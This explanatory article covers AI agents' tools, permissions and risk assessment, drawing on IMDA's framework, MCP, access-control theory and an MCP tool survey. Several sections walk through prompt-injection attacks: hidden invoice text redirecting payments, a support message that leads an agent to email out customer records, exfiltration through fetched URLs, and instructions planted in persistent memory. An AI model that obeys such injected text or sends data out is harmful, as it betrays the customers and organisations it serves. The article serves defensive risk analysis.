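# How an AI agent's tools determine what it can do and how risky it is

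## What is an AI agent's action space?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can work through a task in several steps. The model takes in text and puts out text. The agent does everything else, such as looking up an order, editing a file or paying a bill, through tools, which are functions that the surrounding software runs when the model requests them. The agent's action space is the set of actions that its tools and their permissions allow. For example, a chatbot with no tools can tell a customer that her refund is on its way, but it would need a tool connected to a payment system to send the refund.

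Companies that deploy agents usually buy the model ready-made and have little control over how it behaves, but they do choose its tools. The action space is therefore the part of an agent that they control most directly, and a sensible place to start when judging what could go wrong.

### The agent loop

For the software around the model, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, use the word *harness*. The harness composes the prompts, processes the model's answers, calls the tools, keeps track of the state of the task and repeats the cycle until the task is finished. Suppose that an online retailer (an invented one) uses an agent to keep its customer records up to date, and a customer writes in to say that she has moved. The loop then runs as follows:

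1. The software sends the model the customer's message, together with a list of the tools it may call.
2. The model replies with a request in a fixed format, which names a tool and the values to pass to it.
3. The software checks the request and runs the tool, which here changes one entry in the customer database.
4. The software sends the conversation back to the model with the tool's result added at the end.
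5. The model either requests another tool, in which case the software repeats steps 3 and 4, or writes its final answer.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, says the model never runs anything on its own. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes much the same process, with the developer's application again executing the code, so the arrangement is not unique to Anthropic.

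A tool definition needs a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which lists the values that the tool accepts. The retailer's tool for editing a record could look like this in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

```json
{
  "name": "update_customer",
  "description": "Change one field of a customer's record.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "customer_id": { "type": "string" },
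      "field": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["email", "phone", "delivery_address"]
      },
      "new_value": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["customer_id", "field", "new_value"]
  }
}
```

The model's request to use it would then contain:

```json
{
  "name": "update_customer",
  "arguments": {
    "customer_id": "C-20417",
    "field": "delivery_address",
    "new_value": "14 Mill Lane, Leeds"
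  }
}
```

The definition limits the agent to three fields and gives it no way to delete a customer. But these limits hold only if the software enforces them, because a model can produce a request that breaks the schema or names a tool that does not exist.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems such as databases, search engines and calendars. A program called an MCP server publishes a list of tools in the format above, and any agent whose software follows the standard can read the list and call the tools. MCP's main developer kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the 28 July announcement of the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). MCP's rules for tools require servers to validate every input and control access. If a value is out of range, the server returns an error, which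 the model can use to correct the request and try again.

Most tools that reach another system also need a credential, such as a key, token or login, that makes the other system accept the agent's requests. The retailer's database accepts the change of address because the software attaches a database login to it. The model doesn't need to receive that login. As Anthropic explains, the model receives only the tool's schema and result, never the code behind it. Credentials still affect the action space because an MCP server may show each caller only the tools that caller's credential covers, so two agents with the same model and server can differ in what they can do.

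The deployer largely decides how much checking happens in step 3. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* describes ready-made software that runs the model's tool calls automatically, and it directs developers to write their own loop if they want human approval, custom logging or conditional execution. MCP recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. With some tools, the deployer cannot step in between calls. Anthropic runs its web search and code execution tools on its own servers, where a single request can trigger several searches or code runs before the deployer's software receives a response.

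### What fixes the action space

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has made the term central to its guidance for organisations that deploy agents. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term to mean the "range of actions the agent can take", including the transactions it can execute. The agent's tools, and the permissions on those tools, determine that range. IMDA first issued the framework in January 2026 and revised it on 20 May, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's briefing *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version is 1.5, which IMDA last updated on 5 June.

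IMDA sorts tools first by the systems they reach:

- **Sandboxes only.** A sandbox is an isolated environment in which code runs with limited access to files, networks and other systems. IMDA describes sandboxed tools as unable to affect any other system, which is true of a sandbox that works as intended.
- **Internal systems.** These tools search or update systems inside the organisation, such as its own databases.
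- **External systems.** These tools retrieve or change data in services that other organisations run.

IMDA then asks whether the agent has read or write access to each system it can reach. Read access lets the agent retrieve information, while write access lets it create, change or delete information. An agent that can only read the customer database cannot damage it but could still leak its contents.

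The number of tools an agent has is a poor measure of its action space. IMDA gives the example of a computer-use agent, whose main tool is a computer with a browser. The agent may have only that one tool, yet it can do anything a person can do by clicking, scrolling and typing.

The term "action space" is older than language-model agents. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, it means the set of actions available in a given state. A chess program's action space is the set of legal moves in the current position, which is short enough to list. A language-model agent whose tool accepts free text or code has too many possible actions to list, so people describe its action space by its tools and permissions instead.

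### Three agents at one retailer

The invented retailer runs three agents on the same model. Its analysis agent answers managers' questions, such as which products customers return most often, by writing and running code on a copy of the order data. Its records agent reads messages from customers and corrects their details. Its payments agent refunds customers and pays suppliers.

| Agent | Tools | Systems reached | Read or write |
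|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis agent | `run_code` | A sandbox that holds a copy of the order data | Reads and writes inside the sandbox only |
| Records agent | `read_message`, `find_customer`, `update_customer` | Internal: the support inbox and the customer database | Reads both, writes to the database |
| Payments agent | `read_order`, `read_invoice`, `issue_refund`, `pay_supplier` | Internal: orders and invoices. External: the card processor and the bank | Reads orders and invoices, sends refunds and payments |

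The records agent and the payments agent both work on production systems, which are live systems that customers and staff depend on or that handle real money. If the records agent enters a wrong address, the next parcel goes to the wrong house. The analysis agent works on a copy of the order data, so if it ruins that copy, customers won't notice and the retailer can make another.

All three agents read text that outsiders wrote. Customers write the messages, suppliers write the invoices, and even the copied order data contains delivery notes that customers typed at checkout. This exposes the agents to prompt injection, in which the model mistakes text in the material it reads for instructions. The mistake is possible because the loop adds each tool's result to the conversation that holds the retailer's instructions, and the model has to work out which text to obey. For example, an invoice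 could contain an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to send the balance to a different account.

IMDA warns that injections can manipulate an agent into leaking or altering data it can access, and partly for that reason lists exposure to external systems as a risk factor. What an attacker gains depends on the agent's action space. A successful injection might make the analysis agent produce a misleading chart, while the same attack on the payments agent might result in a bank transfer.

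### Autonomy and ability

The table does not show how much each agent decides for itself. IMDA treats this as a separate property, autonomy, which it defines as the degree to which an agent can decide how to act towards a goal. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions, which may prescribe every step or leave the plan to the model, and on how involved people are. IMDA's scale of involvement ranges from a person approving every action to the agent finishing its task without asking anyone, with people at most auditing its actions afterwards.

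The retailer can change the payments agent's autonomy while keeping the same model and four tools. A clerk could approve every payment, only payments above £500, or none. The action space is the same in each case, because the agent can still make payments that need approval. IMDA's example of a software-engineering agent fits this reading. IMDA describes an agent that can browse the web and modify files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure, as having a large action space and low autonomy. An agent that can search and read any file to diagnose a problem, but has no write access and no access to external systems, has a smaller action space and more autonomy.

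Unlike an approval, a hard limit shrinks the action space. If the payment software rejects every transfer above £500, that limit is a permission on the tool, and the agent can't make a larger transfer. Telling the model in its prompt to stay below £500 doesn't shrink the action space, because the model may misread or lose track of the instruction and the bank will still accept a larger transfer. IMDA therefore advises organisations to block a tool with access controls instead of relying on a prompt that forbids its use.

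Conversely, an agent's action space can change while its autonomy stays the same. Suppose the records agent works through the customer database overnight with nobody watching. If it has only `find_customer`, it can report in the morning that 300 addresses look out of date. Adding `update_customer` lets it rewrite all 300 before anyone arrives.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, makes a similar distinction between action space and autonomy, but uses *agency* for roughly what IMDA calls action space. It gives the example of an agent that can call only a calculator but runs continuously in the background without supervision, which has little agency but a great deal of autonomy. However, the essay measures autonomy only by how involved the user is. By that measure, an agent that follows a rigid checklist unattended is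 highly autonomous, whereas IMDA would count the checklist as a restriction on its autonomy. IMDA's definition is more useful for judging risk, because a fixed procedure makes an agent more predictable even when nobody is watching it.

Model ability, meaning how well the model performs the tasks it attempts, varies separately from both. The terms are easy to confuse because IMDA uses "capabilities" as another name for action space, while the Knight essay calls an agent capable when it scores well on benchmarks. Suppose the retailer replaces its model with a stronger one and keeps every tool, permission and approval rule. The payments agent's tools still accept the same requests, but the agent will probably match invoices to orders with fewer mistakes. It may also find ways of combining its tools that the old model would have missed, so changing the model can alter a deployment's risk even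 when the tools stay the same.

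## How does a list of tools become the set of things an agent can do?

The retailer chose each agent's tools for certain jobs, such as correcting an address or paying an invoice. Those jobs are the agent's granted actions. Its reachable actions are everything it could do by combining its tools, credentials and network access, whether or not anyone intended it. Even an agent with only three or four simple tools can have many reachable actions that were never granted, and an assessment that covers only the granted actions leaves them out.

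To define the reachable set exactly, treat the agent and its surroundings as a state that each tool call can change. The state includes the tools the agent can call, the credentials it can use, the text in its conversation and the contents of the systems it touches. Let s0 be the state when the task starts, and let A(s) be the calls that the software and the receiving systems would accept in state s. The reachable states R then build up one call at a time:

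```text
R(0)   = { s0 }
R(n+1) = R(n), plus every state that one call in A(s)
         can produce from some state s in R(n)
R      = all the states in R(0), R(1), R(2), ...
```

The reachable actions are the calls in A(s) for every state s in R, together with their effects. A(s) can grow as the agent acts. If the agent reads a file containing a database password and has a tool that accepts passwords, it can make calls that would have failed before. Connecting to another MCP server also expands A(s) by adding that server's tools.

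R covers everything the agent could do, whatever the model chooses. It does not show how likely the model is to take a particular path, which depends on the model and on who wrote the text it reads.

### Modest tools that add up to a leak

Suppose the retailer gives its records agent one more tool, `send_email`, so that it can confirm each change with the customer. The agent can now read support messages, look up customer records and send email. A manager who reviewed these tools one at a time would probably approve each of them. But together they allow the following:

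1. An attacker writes to customer support. The message contains an instruction to look up every customer in Leeds and email their names and phone numbers to an outside address "for the audit".
2. The agent calls `read_message`, which puts that text into the conversation.
3. The model mistakes the text for an instruction from the retailer and calls `find_customer` repeatedly.
4. The model calls `send_email` with the results.

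The database and the mail server accept every call because each is within the agent's permissions. Removing any one of the three tools would break the chain. Restricting `send_email` to addresses already on file would help less than it seems, because the agent can change those addresses with `update_customer`.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes a similar exploit with real tools, in which a single MCP server supplied every part of the chain. The server was for GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It let an agent read private code repositories as well as public issues, which anyone can file. It also let the agent create pull requests, which are proposed code changes, and an attacker could use these to carry the private data out.

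A leak can also happen without an attacker. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, describe a user who asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and later asks it to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a private key, which the agent publishes even though both requests are reasonable and both tools work as intended. They observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

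Adam and colleagues also point out that a tool may do more than its description mentions. In their example, a tool writes a file, as described, but also sends the tool's name and the file's length to a metrics service. An analyst who works from the published tool list would have no reason to suspect the second effect, and may have no way to check the code if the tool runs on someone else's server.

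### Tools whose actions nobody can list

A tool that fetches web pages can also send data out, so the distinction between read and write access, which is useful for databases, does not hold for it. To fetch a page, the software sends the page's full address to the server that hosts it, and an address can include extra text after the page's name. An agent that fetches a page from an attacker's server can therefore put a customer's phone number in the address, and the attacker can collect it from the server's log. The agent has changed no file, and a permissions table would show only read access. Willison extends the point to any tool that can make a web request, including one that loads an image or gives the user a link to click.

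PromptArmor, a security company, demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming environment with a built-in agent. In Willison's account, the attackers hid instructions in tiny type on a web page that posed as an integration guide. The agent collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, then sent them out by visiting a malicious site in its browser.

A fetch tool has one recognisable job, but a shell, which runs typed commands, has as many jobs as there are commands. The same is true of a browser or a code runner with network access. Nobody could list all the possible inputs, since there are about 10^198 strings of 100 printable characters. Many of those strings do nothing, but the useful ones include programs that call other services and programs that act as new tools. The same command can also have different effects on different machines, depending on their files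 and programs. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, add that an agent can read documentation while it works and learn to use a tool nobody had prepared it for.

The practical approach for such tools is to describe the limits on what they can access. For `run_code`, the retailer can list the files the code can open, the network addresses it can contact and the credentials it can reach, even though it can't list everything its analysis agent might do with the tool.

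A general tool also makes it harder to stop an agent from taking a particular action. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of ChatGPT and a user's Google Drive. Even if the user switches off the dedicated Drive tool, ChatGPT can still reach the files through a browser if the user provides a login, or through code execution if the user provides access tokens.

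### Credentials and borrowed rights

What an agent can do also depends on its credentials. In the Drive example, two of the three routes are useless without one. The retailer could give its payments agent its own login at the bank, with permission only to pay existing suppliers. Or it could let the agent use the finance manager's login, which is quicker to arrange but can also add new payees and raise payment limits. The agent can't use those extra rights as long as its only tool is `pay_supplier` and the software keeps the login away from the model. If the retailer adds a browser that is already logged in as the manager, the agent can do whatever the manager can do on the bank's website.

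An attacker who injects instructions into an agent can use the agent's capabilities. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, notes that the agent carries out an injected instruction with all the rights of the person it works for, without that person seeing the attack.

Sharing a login also makes it hard for an investigator to tell whether the agent or the manager made a bad payment, because the bank's log lists every payment as the manager's. Stein raises this problem for agents that use websites built for people, and mentions a proposal to give agents their own identifiers. If the agent has a separate identity, the bank can limit its rights or cancel its access without locking out the manager, though this doesn't make the agent any more careful. In its security guidance for companies, OpenAI likewise asks for authorisation controls that still work when an agent is mistaken or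 misaligned, and for actions that people can audit.

Security engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had given its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, permission to write files in the compiler's home directory so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing data was lost.

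Hardy argues that the compiler's code for writing output was correct when its programmers wrote it. The problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and could not specify which one to use for a particular file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give.

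The records agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It gets its database login from the retailer and its requests from customers, so when a customer asks for somebody else's record, the database returns it because the agent's login is valid. The agent is easier to confuse because the model receives everything as one text, whereas the compiler kept the user's file name separate from its own instructions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists a "cross-tool confused deputy" among the typical weaknesses of tool-using agents.

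Hardy's solution also applies here. When customer C-20417 writes in, the software could give the agent a version of `find_customer` that works only on that customer's record. The model might still follow an injected instruction, but the agent could then leak only data about the person who sent the message. The software would have to verify who that person is, which is harder for email than for a message from a logged-in account.

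Most permissions are cruder than this. A company typically sets them when it connects a tool, using fixed scopes such as "read customers" or "send email". These suit conventional software, because a programmer has specified in advance how it will use its access. An agent decides what to do as it goes, so its scopes have to cover every task it might take on. An agent that needs only one customer's record to correct an address therefore has access to the whole database.

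Fixed scopes also apply to each call in isolation. Publishing code to GitHub is usually fine but harmful if a copied file contains a key, and a rule that simply permits or forbids publishing can't allow the first case and block the second. Adam and colleagues conclude that one fixed policy can prevent such leaks only through blanket restrictions, such as cutting off the network, and they expect users to turn those restrictions off soon. They also object to asking the user to approve every call, because people tire of the prompts and may not understand the commands.

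The paper's alternative is to analyse a tool's code in advance to find every kind of effect it can have, and then send a specific policy with each call, such as permission to write in one folder. The paper reports trying this on a single third-party MCP server, and it assumes that a suitable policy already exists. For an agent like the retailer's, writing that policy may be the harder part.

### Can software work out the reachable set?

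Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that, for access rights in general, no program can take a list of tools and permissions and report everything that could go wrong.

Their model is a table called an access matrix. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. (Subjects also count as objects.) Each cell lists the rights the subject has to the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a sequence of simple operations: entering or deleting a right, or creating or destroying a subject or an object. For example, one command might let a file's owner give another user the right to read it.

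A command *leaks* a right if it enters that right in a cell that didn't already contain it. A starting table is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands leads to a leak of it. The term is neutral, since any useful system lets people share things. To get a meaningful answer, Harrison and colleagues suggest removing from the table the trusted subjects who could pass the right on but won't. Their three theorems are:

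- **Theorem 1.** If every command consists of a single operation, an algorithm can decide whether a starting table is unsafe for a given right.
- **Theorem 2.** In general the question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the correct answer for every system and every starting table.
- **Theorem 3.** If no command can create subjects or objects, the question is decidable but complete for polynomial space. The worst cases are as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and probably take exponential time.

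In the proof of Theorem 2, Harrison and colleagues use the access matrix to simulate a Turing machine. They represent each cell of the tape by a subject, and use rights to record the cell's symbol and the machine's current state. Each move of the machine becomes a command, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject. The system leaks a particular right exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can decide in general whether a Turing machine will reach its final state, so none can decide in general whether the right will leak.

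In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's paper, but Theorem 2 still holds. One error is in the proof of how hard the single-operation case is, which wrongly assumes that removing rights never matters.

The result is much less alarming for a small, fixed set of tools. None of the records agent's tools can grant a right or create an account, so its table of rights never changes and the retailer can simply read it. If the retailer's three agents could pass one another three kinds of right over ten systems, the table would have room for 3 × 10 × 3 = 90 entries. If the rules only add rights, a program can keep applying every rule that fits until nothing changes, which takes at most 90 additions. If a rule can remove one right while granting another, the program may have to search up to 2^90 (about 10^27)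 different tables, though ordinary rules would reach only a tiny fraction of them.

Theorem 2 is relevant when an agent can keep creating things that hold rights of their own, such as accounts, access tokens or further agents. No general checker can decide whether every deployment of that kind is safe. It may still be possible to prove that a particular deployment is safe, and Harrison and colleagues say that people who verify operating systems just have to work on restricted or individual cases. Such cases can be easy to check. According to *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* in Matt Bishop's textbook on computer security, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system in the same year whose security can be decided in time proportional to its size. A company that wants to know what its agent can reach would do well to stop it from creating accounts and tokens.

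The more serious limitation for agents is that the model covers rights but leaves out most of what programs do with data. In the email attack on the records agent, nobody gains a right. The attacker receives a copy of what was in the database but never gets access to the database itself. The retailer could therefore lose its customer list even if it had proved that no right will ever leak.

### Two rules of thumb

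Willison offers a test of whether an agent is vulnerable to data theft that doesn't require working out everything the agent can do. An agent is vulnerable if it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. He argues that as long as nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, people who mix tools from different sources can stay safe only by avoiding this combination.

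He is scornful of products that claim to block 95% of injections, and the arithmetic supports him. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses the example of an imaginary assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. The rule is that an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it changes state or communicates externally. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a summary of Meta's post, presents the rule as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as having a person approve its actions, according to Blockchain.News'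 *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

The tests give different results for the retailer's agents with their original tools:

| Agent | Untrusted text | Private data or sensitive systems | Can send data out | Can change other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis agent | Delivery notes | Copied order data | No, if the sandbox has no network access and its answers can't contain links or images | No |
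| Records agent | Customers' messages | Customer database | No | Yes, it edits records |
| Payments agent | Suppliers' invoices | Orders, card processor and bank | Yes, if payments carry a reference that the recipient can read | Yes, it moves money |

The payments agent fails both tests. The records agent passes Willison's, because it has no obvious way to send data out, but fails Meta's, because an attacker could use it to alter records. Meta's test is better for agents that write to live systems, where data theft is only one of the dangers.

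Critics of the Rule of Two have focused on human approval. Evoke Security (2025) objects that it shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". That is a strong claim from a company that sells security products, but Adam and colleagues also worry that people will tire of prompts. The rule also conflicts with what companies want from agents. McKerchar reports that agents already used in companies often have all three of Willison's ingredients, and the payments agent seems to need both to read invoices and to pay them.

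An agent that passes the test can also do a lot of damage by mistake, because the rule is about prompt injection. The agent that published a private key needed only access to private data and a way to publish it, with no untrusted text involved. Meta's diagram, as Conffab describes it, nonetheless labels every combination of two properties "Safe".

The words "within a session" also exclude attacks that span more than one session. An attacker could get the records agent to save an instruction in a customer's address field, where a different agent might read it the following week. An assessor who checks each session separately would miss that, so it makes sense to treat any text from outsiders as untrusted even after it has been stored in the company's own database.

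### What tools people give their agents

Stein has made the largest attempt so far to measure which tools are available to agents and which of them people install. The study covers 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers, published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein began with 73,338 candidates, found mainly on GitHub and on Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to weed out entries that weren't really servers. The same model then classified the tools. Stein argues that five attributes of tools enlarge the action space and amplify risk:

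| Attribute | How Stein measured it | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Direct impact | Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent | Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads |
| Generality | Narrow tools work in a constrained setting, such as one company's service, while general-purpose tools open up an unconstrained one, such as the web | General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads |
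| Task domain and stakes | Matching tools to the US Department of Labor's list of occupational tasks, with workers' ratings of how much their decisions matter | Software and IT account for 67% of tools and 90% of server downloads |
| Geography | The internet addresses behind a subset of the downloads | About half come from the United States, 20% from Western Europe and 5% from China |
| AI co-authorship | Traces of coding agents in a server's public history | The share of new servers with such traces rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026 |

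The number of public tools grew from about 4,900 to 177,000 between January 2025 and February 2026, and monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 to 14 million. Action tools make up 36% of published tools, while perception tools, which read information, make up 51%. Action tools' rise to 65% of downloads therefore reflects what people chose to install. Browser and computer-control tools accounted for most of that rise. Among servers from registered companies, action tools' share rose even more, from 21% to 71%.

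The two trends are closely connected. General-purpose servers offer tools whose actions nobody can list, and 94% of these servers' downloads involved action tools, which can change things. Most action tools support medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems, but finance has more high-stakes ones than the overall pattern would predict, including a growing number that can make payments.

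The model's labels are more reliable for direct impact than for generality. Stein had people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning classify samples of 100 items each without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on direct impact and 72% on generality. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.7 for direct impact and 0.3 for generality, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The rise in action tools is therefore considerably better supported than the nine-point rise in general-purpose ones. UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same study, gives a slightly different starting share for action tools, 24%.

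The download figures have larger problems. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download counts. A download records an installation, which may happen automatically each time someone starts a new virtual machine. It doesn't show whether an agent ever called the tool. Stein also counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. Installing a server with 15 action tools and five perception tools adds 15 to the action total and five to the perception total, even if the agent only ever reads. A few popular servers with many action tools could therefore account for much of the trend.

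The sample leaves out servers that run remotely, copies on private mirrors and companies' internal tools. This probably tilts it towards programmers, and Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what companies run every day. The numbers are therefore good evidence that developers increasingly want agents that can act, but much weaker evidence that actions make up 65% of what agents do.

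Stein expects tool counts to become less informative as general-purpose tools spread, because you can't tell what agents do in a browser from the number of browser installations. As a partial substitute, Stein suggests tracking published "skills", which are written workflows for particular tasks and so give a better idea of what people use general-purpose tools for.

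## How is the risk of an agent assessed from the access it has?

IMDA asks organisations to assess an agent's risk by judging how likely something is to go wrong and how severe the impact would be. Both matter because an agent with access to a system won't necessarily damage it, and some damage is minor. Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework lists five factors for likelihood and five for severity, and both lists include access to external systems. IMDA doesn't present the lists as complete. It also warns that ordinary software with fixed rules suits some jobs better than an agent.

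### What makes a failure costly

Impact depends partly on how much error the agent's work can tolerate. IMDA contrasts an agent that carries out financial transactions, which need a high degree of accuracy, with one that summarises internal meetings. Impact also depends on how many business processes rely on the agent and how important they are. If the retailer's warehouse, couriers and help desk all use the same customer database, one wrong entry by the records agent affects all of them.

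An agent with access to sensitive data, such as personal or confidential information, could leak it. The risk is greater if the agent has persistent memory, which keeps information from one session to the next, because the agent may store one customer's details and reveal them while helping another.

An agent with access to external systems can harm people outside the organisation. It might send private data to another company's service, or disrupt that service by making too many requests.

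The scope of an agent's actions covers whether it can write as well as read, and how many different things it can do. An agent with a few predefined tools carries less risk than one with a computer-use tool.

The last impact factor is reversibility. An agent that books a meeting at the wrong time can rebook it, but nobody can unsend an email to a customer. IMDA notes that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers an obligation, such as a contract or a sale. Reversibility also depends on timing. Before the parcel leaves the warehouse, the retailer can correct a wrong address in seconds.

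### What makes a failure likely

An agent is less predictable when it has more autonomy or a more complex task. IMDA measures complexity by the number of steps and how much analysis each one needs. Picking out the action points from a meeting transcript is therefore a simpler task than applying a nuanced data-sharing policy to outside requests. The chance of a mistake grows with each step, so an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, has about an 18% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 steps.

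IMDA added two likelihood factors in the May revision. One is whether an outside company provides or runs the agent, which limits what the organisation can see and control. This seems to make the probability of failure harder to estimate more than it raises that probability. The other is the complexity of the whole system, especially when several agents interact. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent, which protects revenue, blocks refunds above a threshold. Each agent could pass its own tests, and the customer would still be promised a refund that the company doesn't pay.

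The remaining likelihood factor is exposure to external systems. IMDA lists external systems under both likelihood and impact because incoming text can contain a prompt injection, which makes failure more likely, while outgoing data and requests can harm third parties, which makes failure more severe. An agent can have one kind of exposure without the other. For example, an agent that reads supplier price lists downloaded by a clerk is exposed to outside text but has no connection for sending anything out. When an agent has both, the effects multiply. If a connection doubles the chance of a failure and doubles the average harm from one, the expected harm is four times as large.

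IMDA gives no weights for combining the factors, so each organisation has to devise its own method. One of the framework's case studies is Dayos, a company that builds automation software and uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then sorted them into tiers:

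| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the user, without an engineer |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, permission changes | Nothing |

Dayos reasons that every action in tier 1 is reversible, so a biweekly audit of a sample is enough. That is questionable for password resets and access requests, because whether an action is reversible depends on what other people can do before someone reverses it. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can lock the account again, but the impostor may already have copied its contents.

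### OpenClaw: the factors applied to a real agent

IMDA's *Case Study* (14 May 2026) applies the framework to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. OpenClaw came out in November 2025 and spread quickly, partly because it needs little setup. By default it has the same privileges as the user account that installs it, so it can open any file the user can, including the keys and login tokens that OpenClaw stores. It therefore has access to sensitive data and can take a wide range of actions before anyone gives it a task.

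OpenClaw's exposure to outsiders is just as broad. Once a user connects it to a shared Slack channel, it may accept instructions from anyone there. Users also add skills to it, often from a public marketplace called ClawHub, where Koi Security found 341 malicious skills on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. By late April, the vulnerability tracker OpenCVE listed more than 400 security flaws related to OpenClaw, including over 100 rated high and over 10 rated critical. These counts partly reflect how closely researchers were looking, and IMDA says that newer versions have fixed many of the flaws.

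The OpenClaw case study shows that persistent memory makes an attack more likely to work as well as making a leak worse. The factor tables mention only the second effect. An attacker could get OpenClaw to remember to gather all relevant data in one place when it prepares a financial report. A later message could tell it to export any such collection to an external backup. Neither instruction looks alarming, but together they would make OpenClaw send the company's accounts to the attacker the next time someone asks for a report.

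A stored instruction also survives a restart. In its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw*, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore tells organisations to rebuild a compromised agent from a known-good version and to extend the recovery to its memory where relevant.

IMDA's advice follows from these factors. It recommends keeping the open-source version of OpenClaw away from financial transactions and critical systems, running it on a separate device, and replacing one agent that has broad access with several narrow ones, such as one for the calendar and one for coding. It also recommends that a person approve irreversible or high-stakes actions. The case study doesn't estimate how much any of these measures reduces the risk. IMDA acknowledges that limiting access makes a personal assistant less useful, and it asks users who grant broad access to accept the risk deliberately rather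 than leave the default settings in place.

### GovTech's list of specific risks

The retailer can use a factor list to see that its payments agent is riskier than its analysis agent, but not to find out exactly what might happen. A team at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, developed the *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* (ARC) to identify those specific risks. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee) explains that ARC assesses what a system can do instead of which tools it has. Several search tools do the same job, while GitHub's single MCP server allows many different actions, so separate rules for every tool would be inconsistent and soon out of date.

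ARC lists 13 capabilities, including code execution, business transactions and official communication. It also examines an agent's components, such as its model and memory, and the design of the system around it. A governance team builds a register in which every risk has to meet three conditions:

- It originates in a component, a design choice or a capability.
- It comes about because the agent fails, because an outsider manipulates the agent, or because a tool or resource malfunctions.
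- It leads to a recognised harm, such as a data breach or a service outage.

One entry in the register concerns poorly built tools that don't check a user's identity or permissions before a privileged action. None of IMDA's factors directly covers tool quality, so an assessor using only those factors could easily overlook this risk. Each entry in the register includes recommended controls.

The team then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and keeps the risks that reach a minimum on both. Khoo and colleagues work through two hypothetical systems:

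| System | Risks that apply | Minimum impact | Minimum likelihood | Risks that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A research agent that searches the web and writes reports | 38 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| A coding agent that builds and deploys simple web apps | 48 | 3 | 3 | 25 |

The coding agent keeps more risks partly because its imagined owner is more cautious, so the last column doesn't compare the two systems on equal terms. The scores also depend heavily on judgement. For example, Khoo and colleagues rate the likelihood of the agent deleting database tables as 4 out of 5, though they describe it as relatively rare and hard to reproduce.

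Requiring a minimum score for both impact and likelihood is a more serious weakness. The research agent's thresholds would exclude a risk with the highest possible impact and a likelihood of 3, although it might be the only risk that could ruin the company. A retailer that used ARC for its payments agent should keep every risk with catastrophic impact, however unlikely it seems.

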